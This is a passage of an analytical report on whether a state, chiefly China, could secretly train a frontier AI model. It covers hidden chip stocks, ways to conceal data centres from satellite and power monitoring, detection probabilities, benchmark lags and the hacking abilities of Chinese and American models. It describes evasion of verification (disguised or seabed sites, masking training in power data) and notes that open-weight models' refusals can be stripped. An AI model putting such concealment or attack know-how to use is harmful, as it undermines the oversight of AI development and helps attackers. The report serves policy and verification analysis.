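The official Chinese total for March 2026, 1,882 exaflops, also equals about 1.9 million H100s at 16-bit precision. The close match may be partly coincidence, since owners of smuggled chips have little reason to report them. CNAS (2025), a Washington research institute, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median of 140,000.

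Supply has since grown, with the official total rising by 710 exaflops, the equivalent of about 720,000 H100s, between March and September 2026. Huawei planned to make about 600,000 Ascend 910C chips in 2026, according to an unconfirmed Bloomberg report cited in Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*. Its smaller rival Cambricon was aiming for 500,000 chips, but Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026* doubts that it can get enough factory capacity and memory.

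Memory is now the main limit on Chinese AI chip production. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* calculates that SMIC could make tens of millions of Ascend dies (the bare processors) a year if it made no other advanced chips. But each AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory to deliver data as fast as it can process it, and South Korean companies dominate the supply. Epoch AI therefore expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, even with stockpiled and smuggled memory.

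A change in American export policy could alter this sooner than growth in Chinese chip production. If the United States exported three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in a year, China would gain more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*.

### What diverting 100,000 chips would cost

The equivalent of 100,000 H100s is about 5% of China's stock at the end of 2025, or a little under 4% of the official total for September 2026. Supplying it with new chips would take about 125,000 Ascend 910Cs, a fifth of Huawei's planned output for the year. China's companies could bear that loss if the state spread it among them.

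They would feel it much more if the state wanted an existing cluster in one place. Even Horinger would be too small. Building a replacement with Chinese chips would cost roughly as much as Alibaba's total capital expenditure from July to September 2026. It would also take time, because Huawei's chips take around eight months to make, compared with about three at the Taiwanese chip maker TSMC, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. The company that lost the cluster would have to delay its own models, and its customers and rivals would want to know why.

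A state could instead assemble chips from many owners, but that makes training harder. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the domestic chip supply as scattered among developers and prone to defects, which makes large runs much more difficult, though not impossible. The delivery company Meituan has since said it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines. If that is true, a run on two or three times as many Chinese chips seems feasible.

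Matching the largest training run that Colossus 2 could do, however, would take nearly half of the computing power China reported in September 2026, and the country's AI companies could hardly operate normally without it.

### Untraced chips and hidden chips

If outsiders could account for every AI chip in the world, a covert frontier project would have nowhere to get its chips. They are far from that. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, a study from July 2026, report that researchers had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owned them. Researchers had identified the facilities that housed only 15% of the total, or about 3 million. (The figures come from Epoch AI, whose other publications suggest that the unit is H100-equivalents.)

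Of the 4.5 million chips without a known owner, the data list 1.12 million only as China's. The other 3.36 million belong to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. "Untraced" means only that nobody has used public information to match a chip to a named company, so these millions don't necessarily leave room for dozens of secret projects. A university with 500 chips, a regional cloud company or a hospital group may never have published what it owns, without trying to hide anything.

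Epoch AI calculates much of the "Other" category by estimating total sales and subtracting what it thinks the large companies hold, so any mistake about a large company moves chips into or out of "Other". According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, a correction on 15 April 2026 removed around 1 million H100-equivalents from the category because the calculation had not properly subtracted the chips owned by Oracle, an American cloud company. The error was about ten times the number of chips the example run needs, so an analyst looking for secret clusters before the correction could have mistaken it for hidden chips.

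The 85% of chips without a known location are even weaker evidence of secrecy, because Epoch AI looked for sites large and visible enough to check from public sources, and most of them belong to companies such as Google and Microsoft. Coverage of China is thinner. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the available figures for Chinese clusters as lower bounds, because they include only verified systems and the country's computing infrastructure is opaque.

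Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of the 4.5 million chips, leaving about a million unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. The largest cluster is probably smaller, since no single state is likely to own all the missing chips. But it could also be larger, because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, like the supercomputer survey, records who owns chips, not who uses them.

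### The people a secret run needs

DeepSeek's small staff suggests that a few hundred good researchers can get close to the frontier, at least when they can build on published work. A secret project would also need technicians at the data centre every day. Meta's 2024 training run for Llama 3, which Teague and colleagues cite, used 16,384 H100s and had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. If failures rise in proportion to the number of chips, a cluster of 100,000 would be interrupted about every half hour. Many repairs require someone to unplug and reseat a part or clean dust off an optical fibre.

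Including builders, electricians, suppliers and guards, perhaps 1,000 people would know enough to be useful to a foreign intelligence service. If each had a 0.1% chance a year of revealing the project by defecting, boasting or carrying a hacked phone, the chance that at least one would do so within three years would be about 95%. If strict security cut each person's chance to 0.01% a year, the total would fall to about 26%. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but they show why a state would keep the team small and tell most members very little.

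### What satellites and power data reveal

A satellite image can show a data centre's halls, cooling equipment, backup generators and electrical substation, but not the type or number of chips inside. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* finds that such images can be used to check a company's construction claims and estimate capacity roughly. Epoch AI estimated Horinger's computing power from satellite images, a model of its cooling equipment, company statements and what it knew about Huawei's chips, but Huawei was not trying to hide the site.

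Cooling reveals most data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten work out how the signs weaken as a site gets smaller. The table uses their round figure of one kilowatt per H100-equivalent for the smaller sites and the estimate above for the largest.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | Seen from above | Seen in electricity records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 130 megawatts | Very large cooling plant | A load as large as a big factory's |
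| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual on so small a building | Noticeable, but many factories use as much |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | Similar to many large buildings |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | One of millions of medium-sized customers |

Undisguised sites that use more than about 10 megawatts can be reliably found in satellite images, and the example run draws 13 times that much power. The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single test, in which image-recognition software found every data centre above that size and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies have better images and more analysts, so they can probably do better.

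A state could avoid the threshold by dividing the chips among 100 sites of 1,000 each. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that spreading training over many small clusters makes inspections for hidden sites less effective. Dividing the chips would do less to stop informants, or investigators who trace the chips from the factory. It would make the project harder to spot by satellite, but the project would also need fast connections between the sites and technicians at all 100, so more people would know something about it.

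Electricity records may not distinguish an AI data centre from other heavy users. A cluster of 100,000 chips draws steady power day and night, which is unusual for an office or a shop but normal for an aluminium smelter or a paper mill. Even a very large computing load may have nothing to do with AI, since American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States, some of which use up to 500 megawatts. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) points out that an intelligence service would probably have to steal a foreign country's records, and that a state could put the data centre inside a power station, where its consumption would be hard to separate from the station's own.

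More detailed measurements could show what the chips are doing. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tests ways to hide training from someone monitoring a data centre's power draw. The best one escaped detection in about one run in seven after a day, but it needed 93% more compute to train an equally good model. At that rate, the example run would take 280 days instead of 145. Power monitoring is more useful for checking known data centres than for finding secret ones, because someone first has to choose a site and get readings from it.

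### Purchases and informants

Buying 100,000 chips leaves records with makers, shippers, banks and customs officers. The PLA's public tenders also reveal some of its purchases. An analyst at the Jamestown Foundation studied several hundred tenders from six months of the PLA's procurement network for evidence of which chips military buyers wanted, according to a Reuters report in the Taipei Times (2025). Reuters could not verify all of the tenders. C4ADS (2026), an American organisation that investigates illicit networks, found references to American and Taiwanese technology in government documents on data-centre projects in Xinjiang.

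The buyers in both cases were not trying very hard to hide. A covert project would buy through front companies or take chips straight from Huawei. Smuggling shows how much hardware a determined buyer can get without being caught. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The $3.2 billion difference would buy about 100,000 H100s at mid-2025 prices, enough for the example run. Epoch AI published the discrepancy in September 2026, months after the last of those shipments, and the trade figures don't show where the servers went.

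Customs data can therefore reveal that a country has more chips than it admits, but someone still has to connect the chips to a project. Informants are most useful for this because they can report what a building is for, which no satellite image shows. Wasil and colleagues suggest rewards and legal protection for people who report secret AI work. They cite an American case in which three informants revealed the misuse of customer funds at the brokerage Merrill Lynch and shared $83 million in awards. An engineer at a Chinese military site could not expect such protection at home and would risk a long prison sentence or worse.

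### Underwater, underground and disguised sites

Teague and colleagues examined whether a state could hide a 100,000-chip cluster on the seabed. Cold water would cool the chips, and undersea power cables already carry much larger loads. The cluster would need 75 to 100 sealed capsules of 2 megawatts each. China's partly submerged data centre near Shanghai, one of very few in commercial use, was operating at 2.3 megawatts in May 2026.

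Once the capsules were in place, outsiders would struggle to find them. The heat would disperse before it reached the surface, except in shallow or calm water, and an underwater microphone would need to be within roughly 5 to 20 kilometres to detect them. Even then, the hum of the transformers would sound like a wind farm or a pumping station.

Building and repairing the cluster would be much harder to hide. About 60 ships can lay submarine cables, perhaps 20 to 30 of them can handle the power cables such a cluster needs, and satellites can track them. A failure every half hour is also a serious problem when the chips are 35 metres down in a sealed steel tube, because the state would have to install many spares or send ships back repeatedly. Teague and colleagues conclude that the plan makes sense only for a rich state that cares more about secrecy than about cost or speed.

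They think a state would find it easier to build in a mine or an excavated cavern, where technicians can reach the machines and the digging can pass for mining. They think an ordinary-looking industrial building would be easiest of all, since lorries, workers and electrical equipment attract little attention there. These are brief judgements at the end of a study about the sea, so they deserve less weight than its other findings. An underground site still has to get rid of 130 megawatts of heat. Wasil and colleagues note that a state could pump the heat into a large body of water. Disguising the site as a steelworks would explain its heat and power use, but an analyst might eventually notice that it produced no steel.

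The simplest way to hide a secret training project may be to run it in an existing data centre. China already has dozens with more than 10,000 AI chips each, and the owner of one could claim to be serving ordinary customers while the state trained its model there. Satellite images would show the building and researchers might even list its chips, but outsiders would not learn from either whose model was being trained. Secrecy would then depend almost entirely on the people involved keeping quiet, including the data centre owner's staff.

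Koopmanschap and Barten judge that a site of 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult to hide, but that nobody can rule one out with full confidence. They add that there is little research on what active concealment can achieve. Their judgment fits the evidence for a 2025 training run. A site with a million chips would be much harder to hide, and a state's only reasonable option would probably be to hide what the site was for.

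### The military complex near Beijing

The best-known suspected site for a secret AI project is Beijing Military City, a complex of about 1,500 acres that China is building southwest of the capital. Joe Webster, a senior fellow at the Atlantic Council, an American research institute, argues in *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program* that the complex could conceal a data centre for developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could do most mental work as well as people. He was giving his personal opinion.

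He argues that the complex's military purpose explains the heavy security, that there are signs of underground construction, and that a nearby lake could cool the computers and partly mask their heat. The site also has room for a very large number of chips in one place, which suits training.

This evidence shows that the site would be suitable, but so would many other places. A data centre with 10,000 chips fits into about 2,000 square metres, so one with 100,000 might need only 20,000 square metres, or about five acres. Hundreds of military bases have that much room, and a fair number are presumably near a lake or river.

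Webster himself writes that there is no public evidence of large-scale AI computing facilities there. He bases this on a preliminary review and says he is not a specialist in such images. He adds that China's leaders would try to conceal any evidence if they were committed to a covert project. That is true, but evidence would also be missing if no project existed.

American intelligence officials have a more ordinary explanation for the digging. According to Taiwan News, they believe the holes will hold bunkers to protect Chinese leaders in a war. A former US intelligence official said the size of the complex suggests it will replace the existing wartime command centre in the Western Hills. Renny Babiarz, a former analyst at the US satellite imagery agency, saw several possible underground facilities joined by passageways, but said a fuller assessment needed more information.

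A command centre would need the guards, the tunnels and the secrecy whether or not it also contained AI chips, so those features hardly change the probability of a covert AI project. New high-voltage lines, a large substation or unexplained warm water in the lake would be much better evidence, because a command centre has no obvious need for 130 megawatts.

### What silence proves

The earlier example of an analyst who finds no sign of a covert project used Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Let *p* be the probability of a covert project before anyone looks, and *d* the chance that someone would have detected the project if it existed. If nobody has detected anything, the new probability is

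*p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)]

If the prior probability of a covert state project is 20%, a figure chosen for illustration, a project would exist in 200 of 1,000 hypothetical worlds. If detection is 90% likely, outsiders would find the project in 180 of those worlds and miss it in 20. They would therefore find nothing in 820 worlds, the 800 without a project and the 20 with a hidden one. If outsiders have found nothing, the probability of a project is 20 divided by 820, or about 2%.

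If outsiders have a 30% chance of detecting a secret project, finding no evidence lowers the estimated probability that one exists only slightly, from 20% to about 15%. Out of 1,000 possible cases, 200 would include a project and outsiders would miss 140 of them, so 140 of the 940 cases without a detection would still include one. A starting estimate of 50% would fall to about 41%.

None of these numbers is a measurement. The evidence on detection suggests that *d* is higher for a new site with hundreds of thousands of chips than for a project in an existing data centre, and very low for a team that adapts a model on 100 chips in a container. Using several detection methods raises *d*, but the gain is limited because a good disguise can defeat more than one of them. For example, a building that passes for a factory can fool people checking either satellite images or electricity bills.

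Intelligence agencies may also detect a covert project and say nothing, since publishing a discovery can reveal how they made it. Suppose an agency has a 90% chance of finding such a project but would make only a third of its discoveries public. The public would then have a 30% chance of hearing about it. If an analyst inside the agency and a newspaper reader both start with a 20% estimate that a project exists, and neither sees any sign of one, the analyst should lower that estimate to about 2%, but the reader only to about 15%. The one-third is a guess and may be too low for a project this important, because officials who wanted more money for their own country's AI would have a strong reason to leak the discovery.

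## What tests of Chinese models show about the distance to the frontier

Outsiders can test the models that Chinese companies release, but not any that a state keeps secret. In 2026 most estimates put the best released Chinese models four to eight months behind the best American ones. The estimates vary partly because of real differences between models and between skills, and partly because testers calculated the gap in different ways.

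### How testers measure a lag

A capability lag is the time between one group of models reaching a level of performance and another group reaching it. Testers measure performance with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, and usually combine results from several into one score for each model.

CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, adapts a method from exam research called item response theory. Each model has an ability, θ, and each task has a difficulty, δ. The chance that the model solves the task is

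1 / (1 + *e*^(δ − θ))

A model succeeds half the time on tasks whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI finds the ability and difficulty values that best fit all the results and puts the abilities on a scale where a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. CAISI (2026) gave 800 points to DeepSeek V4 Pro and 1,260 to OpenAI's GPT-5.5. This 460-point lead multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the tasks that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving.

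Converting a gap in points into months also requires choosing a method, because companies release models at intervals and two models rarely have the same score. Suppose American models score 100 in January and 120 in July, and a Chinese model scores 110 in October. The Chinese model is at most nine months behind, because it has passed the January model, and at least three months behind, because it has not reached the July model. A straight line through the American scores passes 110 in April, which gives a lag of six months. The blogger scaling01 describes all three methods in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* and prefers the fitted line.

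The gap also depends on the date of the comparison. If the next Chinese model in this example comes out the following April, China is a full year behind on the day before the release, even though its developers may have made steady progress.

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn against using one set of benchmarks for every period, because each benchmark suits the models of its time. Once all the leading models score close to 100% on a test, it can no longer distinguish between them, and those that were behind seem to have caught up.

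### General ability

CAISI tested V4 Pro in April 2026 on nine benchmarks in hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and maths. The model performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro was level with GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which were about two months old.

Two of CAISI's benchmarks use questions that are not public, so developers are unlikely to have trained on them. V4 Pro did much worse than GPT-5.5 on both, scoring 46% against 79% on abstract puzzles from ARC-AGI-2 and 44% against 78% on PortBench, in which a model rewrites a working program in another programming language. But on three maths contests, V4 Pro scored 96–97% and GPT-5.5 scored 96–100%.

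Training on leaked questions can't be the whole explanation, because V4 Pro also did badly on a public set of 285 hacking puzzles, scoring an estimated 32% against GPT-5.5's 71%. A test's difficulty probably matters as much as its secrecy. Even the small GPT-5.4 mini scored at least 90% on the maths contests, which leaves little room for a stronger model to score higher.

CAISI is part of a government that has an interest in the result. But it chose its benchmarks before seeing any scores, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's published results to check that it was running the model properly.

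Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026 and claimed that its coding ability lay between those of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) puts the model's overall ability close to that of GPT-5.2, which was six months old. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 42%, well below even the older Opus 4.6. The fall in the estimated lag, from eight months for V4 Pro to six for GLM-5.2, may be partly due to a change in the tests, since CAISI's published scores for GLM-5.2 do not include the abstract puzzles on which V4 Pro did poorly. CAISI also used a prompt supplied by Z.ai for the maths questions, and without it the scores were 5–10% lower.

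Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks. Every model at the frontier of the index since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14. In May 2026 Epoch AI compared open-weight models, the best of which are mostly Chinese, with closed ones. It found that open-weight models had lagged by four months on average since January, with a gap of 8 points on the index.

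The lag fell from seven months to four, but the gap in ability may hardly have changed, because the same gap in points equals fewer months when the frontier moves faster. Epoch AI calculates that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that pace 8 points takes nearly seven months. The frontier seems to have moved faster recently. GPT-5.2 scored about 152 in December 2025, and Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 174 by November 2026, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. That is about 24 points a year, and at that pace 8 points takes four months.

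Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, estimated a similar lag of 4.4 months by a different method, using the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that, by Mozilla's calculation, this length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, open models would catch up about 15 months after closed models reached the 8-to-12-hour tasks in the comparison. Trends fitted to a few models seldom hold that long, and Mozilla campaigns for open models. Its estimate applies to models running on large hosted systems. An open model small enough for a single server scored about 10 points below the leader on another index, so the lag is longer for people who must run models on their own equipment.

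### Hacking ability

The gap looks somewhat smaller in hacking, the dangerous capability with the best public evidence. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute tested models on 70 short tasks, each requiring a particular skill, such as finding a flaw in a website or working out what a program does without its source code. Models had five attempts per task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months earlier, and V4 Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, released five months before it.

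The institute also ran longer tests in simulated computer networks. One of them, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older, while V4 Pro did worse than a weaker Claude model that was also seven months older. The institute's estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag combines the short and long tests. In 2025 it had found a lag of six to ten months in its internal tests.

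UK AISI gives less weight to the simulated networks because it has only a few of them. The networks also lack human defenders and penalties for setting off alarms, so they show what a model can do against a weakly protected target. Only eight of the 70 short tasks are at expert level, where the most dangerous models would differ most. The testers made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so they probably underestimated those models slightly.

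Moonshot's Kimi K3 narrowed the gap in July but did not close it. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The assessment also used ExploitBench, in which a model must turn a known flaw in the software that runs web pages' code in Google's Chrome browser into a working attack. Kimi K3 did not achieve the most serious result, running its own code on the target, in any of 41 cases, while the best models did so in 20 on average.

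Z.ai followed with GLM-5.3 on 14 August, and estimates of its lag behind the frontier differ. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* cites an estimate of around four months from NIST, the agency that houses CAISI. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimates a longer lag, using a hacking version of Epoch AI's index.

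| Tester | Model | Ability | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese models since 2023 | General | 7 on average |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight models, January–May 2026 | General | 4 on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | 8 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General | 6 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 |
| UK AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, short tasks | Hacking | 5 |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2, short and long tests | Hacking | 4–7 |
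| NIST, cited by The Straits Times | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | About 4 |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6–7 |

For an ordinary criminal, the gap is smaller than the table suggests. CAISI switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, but the public uses them with the safeguards on. GLM-5.2 did not refuse any of ten requests to develop an attack, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove any refusals it has. A slightly weaker model that always helps may be more useful to an attacker than a stronger one that refuses.

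None of these tests measures how far Chinese models lag behind the frontier in biological weapons capability. CAISI checked how often GLM-5.2 would answer sensitive biological questions, but not whether the answers were correct.

### Claims that Chinese models match Mythos

The claim that GLM-5.2 equalled Mythos at finding software flaws comes from a June 2026 Wall Street Journal report. *Chinese AI is now on par with Anthropic in terms of cybersecurity* (2026), which relays the report, limits the claim to "some bug-finding scenarios". It also mentions a test by the security company Semgrep in which GLM-5.2 beat Claude Opus 4.8, but that model is weaker at hacking than Mythos.

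CAISI tested GLM-5.2 and Mythos Preview on the same tasks a few weeks later, and Mythos was far ahead. It scored 57% on ExploitBench against GLM-5.2's 21%, and solved 66% of the hacking puzzles against 39%.

The results may not contradict the Journal, because finding a flaw and exploiting it are different skills. ExploitBench supplies the flaw, so it measures only exploitation. The hacking puzzles require a model to find flaws, but in purpose-made exercises. GLM-5.2 may equal Mythos at spotting certain kinds of flaw in ordinary code, and nobody appears to have published a large test comparing the two on unknown flaws in real software. The broader claim that GLM-5.2 was in the same class as Mythos was wrong.

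A similar claim concerns the flaw-finding tools of 360 Security, a Chinese cybersecurity company. Neither CAISI nor the British institute has included these tools in its published results on Chinese models, so the claim remains unverified. Even if confirmed, it would not show how good the underlying model is, because a security tool combines a model with scanners, databases of known flaws and expert instructions, any of which may account for its success.

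The evidence that GLM-5.3 matches Mythos is stronger. Anthropic reported in September that GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos, according to The Straits Times. Anthropic favours restrictions on Chinese AI and gains when Chinese models look dangerous, but it also gains when its own models look far ahead, so the direction of any bias is unclear.

Whether China had a model of Mythos's class by the end of November 2026 depends on how far GLM-5.3 lagged the frontier. If the lag was four months, GLM-5.3 matched the frontier of mid-April, the month when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 appeared and frontier models' hacking ability jumped. If it was six or seven months, and Barry counts from GLM-5.3's release, the model matched the frontier of January or February, before that jump. Anthropic's test supports the shorter lag. The most defensible answer is that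 GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos at developing attacks, but no independent body has shown that it equals Mythos in all areas.

American frontier models had also improved. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 simulated attacks at least once, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical set.

Several other tests show that GLM-5.3 is dangerous without showing that it matches Mythos. Firefox's developers publish security fixes before users receive the update. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six versions of the browser for about $1,000 each. The model could use the published fixes to locate the flaws, so this again tested exploitation more than discovery.

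The Israeli company A Security tested how well models find vulnerabilities by planting 14 flaws in each of several purpose-built web applications. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws per run, while GLM-5.3 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash each found 86%, a difference of one flaw in 14. The test included models from Google, xAI and OpenAI but none from Anthropic, so it doesn't show how either Chinese model compares with Mythos.

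Metz reports in *A hacking competition shows the power of China's approach to AI* that in the summer the security company Tenzai used Z.ai's models to win a three-month contest to find flaws in real organisations' networks. The result reflects Tenzai's software and expertise as well as the models. It is good evidence that a skilled team can do a great deal with an open-weight model, which is all a state would need to be able to do if it adapted one in secret.

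### From released models to unreleased ones

To match the best released American model, the Chinese state would need an unreleased model four to eight months ahead of the best model Chinese companies have released. It would need a larger lead to match the best American model, released or not, because American companies also have unreleased models.

Until the summer of 2026, Chinese companies released models so quickly that they seemed unlikely to be keeping much better ones private. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish its weights, the parameters that let others run it, by 27 July. Z.ai delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). GLM-5.3 came only two months after GLM-5.2, so any model Z.ai was keeping private that summer was probably no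 more than a few months ahead of its public one.

State funds also buy shares in these companies, including DeepSeek, which is weak evidence that the Chinese government does not have a much better model of its own. A government with such a model would have less need of these companies. But the known stakes are small, and a state might support its commercial developers for economic reasons while running a separate project.

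Qian attributes much of the American worry about a secret Chinese lead to anxiety, since evaluations over the past year have consistently shown China behind. She is right that the evaluations show no sign of a hidden lead, but they would look much the same if a project that had never released anything were ahead.

A report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) gives another reason to doubt a large hidden lead. It finds that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. One way to extract them is distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Distillation helps a follower catch up but does little to help it pass the leader, and it requires the follower to be able to query the stronger model. How much of the progress depends on distillation is disputed, and a developer that has used it may still have good methods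 of its own.

The committee also describes open release as a deliberate Chinese strategy, backed by state policy and money, to make other countries dependent. If so, the companies' habit of publishing their best models is weaker evidence that they will keep doing so, because the state could end the practice if its strategy changed.

Even if developers published every model they trained, an intelligence service could still secretly adapt one. In a statement quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai says that GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training", meaning the later stages of training, which start from a finished base model. If this account is accurate, two months of post-training were enough to produce a large gain in hacking ability. Tests of a released open-weight model therefore measure only the ability an intelligence service would start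 with, and adapting the model could improve it considerably.

### Models that companies now weaken or withhold

Chinese officials were discussing export restrictions in July 2026, and by October the Ministry of Commerce had drafted them. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that the draft would ban the export of AI tools capable of attacking critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets. Models that officials deem "world-leading" could also face limits on their use abroad. The draft was still a proposal in mid-November.

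Companies had already begun to change what they release. Alibaba released its newest flagship Qwen model without the weights, so outsiders can use it but cannot download or alter the full version. Tencent reduced the hacking functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, and Moonshot took a similar approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba may also have had commercial motives.

If a developer reduces a model's hacking ability by leaving material about attacks out of the training data, it may never have built a model with the full ability. If it instead trains a capable model and then suppresses the skill, it still has the stronger earlier version, which a government could ask for. Xiaojian Li, who founded the AI safety firm Fangcun AI, considers the first method cheap and fairly effective, though not perfect. Ding and Anderson do not specify which method each company used.

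Hacking scores for Chinese models released since the autumn are therefore worse evidence of what Chinese developers can build than the scores for GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. Coding tests are a partial check, because writing software and attacking it require much of the same knowledge, and developers still want to advertise their models' coding ability. GLM-5.2 was four months behind the frontier in hacking and six months behind overall. If later Chinese models keep up in coding but fall well behind in hacking, the most likely explanation would be that developers deliberately weakened their hacking ability, and coding scores would be the better guide to what the companies have kept unreleased.

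## What governments obtain from AI companies: early access, misuse and theft

American companies also hold unreleased models. In 2026 the US government obtained one, Anthropic's Claude Mythos, about two months before the public got a restricted version. The government had paid little or nothing towards the model's development. Other governments have probably used American models without permission, and a capable spy agency could try to steal one.

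### How long companies keep models to themselves

A developer has a working model well before its customers do. After the main training run, staff test the model, train it to refuse dangerous requests and correct its faults. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (AI Frontiers, 2025) reports that this period lasts months for the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

In a few cases, public dates indicate how long a company had a model before releasing it. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it seven months later, in March 2023. In July 2025 it announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal standard on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, and said it would not release anything that good at maths for many months. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and released Fable 5, a version with stronger safeguards for general use, nine weeks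 later. Mythos had existed for some time before the announcement, so the full delay was longer.

These cases suggest that companies' public models trail their private ones by roughly two to seven months, though companies choose which dates to publish. At the recent pace of about 24 points a year on Epoch AI's index, that gap is 4 to 14 points. Open-weight models trail public closed models by about 8 points, so the two gaps may be roughly the same size.

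This gap adds to the lag of 4 to 8 months between released models, so a covert Chinese model would have to be 6 to 15 months ahead of anything released in China to match the best American model, released or unreleased.

AI Frontiers expects the gap to grow, because a company whose model speeds up AI research has good reason not to sell it to competitors. Google already had a coding assistant trained on its private data and available only to its engineers. But a developer that spends $40 billion a year on compute also has reason to release its models, because it needs paying customers to cover its costs.

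The evidence for undisclosed capabilities is strongest for companies, because outsiders can eventually check their models. OpenAI and Anthropic announced their models, government testers examined some of them, and the public could later try GPT-4 and Fable 5. No covert state model has gone through any of those steps. But the evidence about companies arrives late, so nobody outside them knows what they hold today, and the estimate of two to seven months assumes that they behave as they have before.

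### What Mythos could do

Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) describes a test of the hacking skill that led Anthropic to restrict Mythos. The test used flaws that became public only after the model's training data ended, so the model could not have learned the answers in training. Researchers gave Mythos the published fixes and measured how quickly it could turn them into attacks.

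Mythos was tested on 21 flaws in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system. It crashed the machine in 18 cases and built eight distinct working attacks, the first in 31 minutes and the slowest in 5.7 hours. Given 18 Firefox fixes, it also built eight attacks that ran code of the attacker's choosing. This speed matters because most cyberattacks use known flaws that the victim has not yet fixed. An organisation may take days or weeks to test and install an update, so an attacker who needs only hours can strike before the update is in place.

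Anthropic's partners also used the model to find unknown flaws. By early June they had found more than 10,000 that they rated high or critical, according to an Anthropic count reported in TechSpot's *Anthropic is blacklisted by the Pentagon and being used by the NSA*.

More than 100 security experts and executives later told the US government that Mythos was "quite good" at this work but "not uniquely good". They were asking for their access back, so they had an incentive to play down the danger. But they had also used rival models for the same tasks, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came out in the same month as Mythos Preview, so any lead Anthropic had over other American companies was probably short.

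### Which agencies got it

The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026) reports that about 50 organisations received Mythos Preview in April through Project Glasswing. Anthropic named only 12 of them. A source told Axios that the NSA was one of the unnamed organisations, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) adds that the NSA's British counterparts had said they could use the model through Britain's AI Security Institute.

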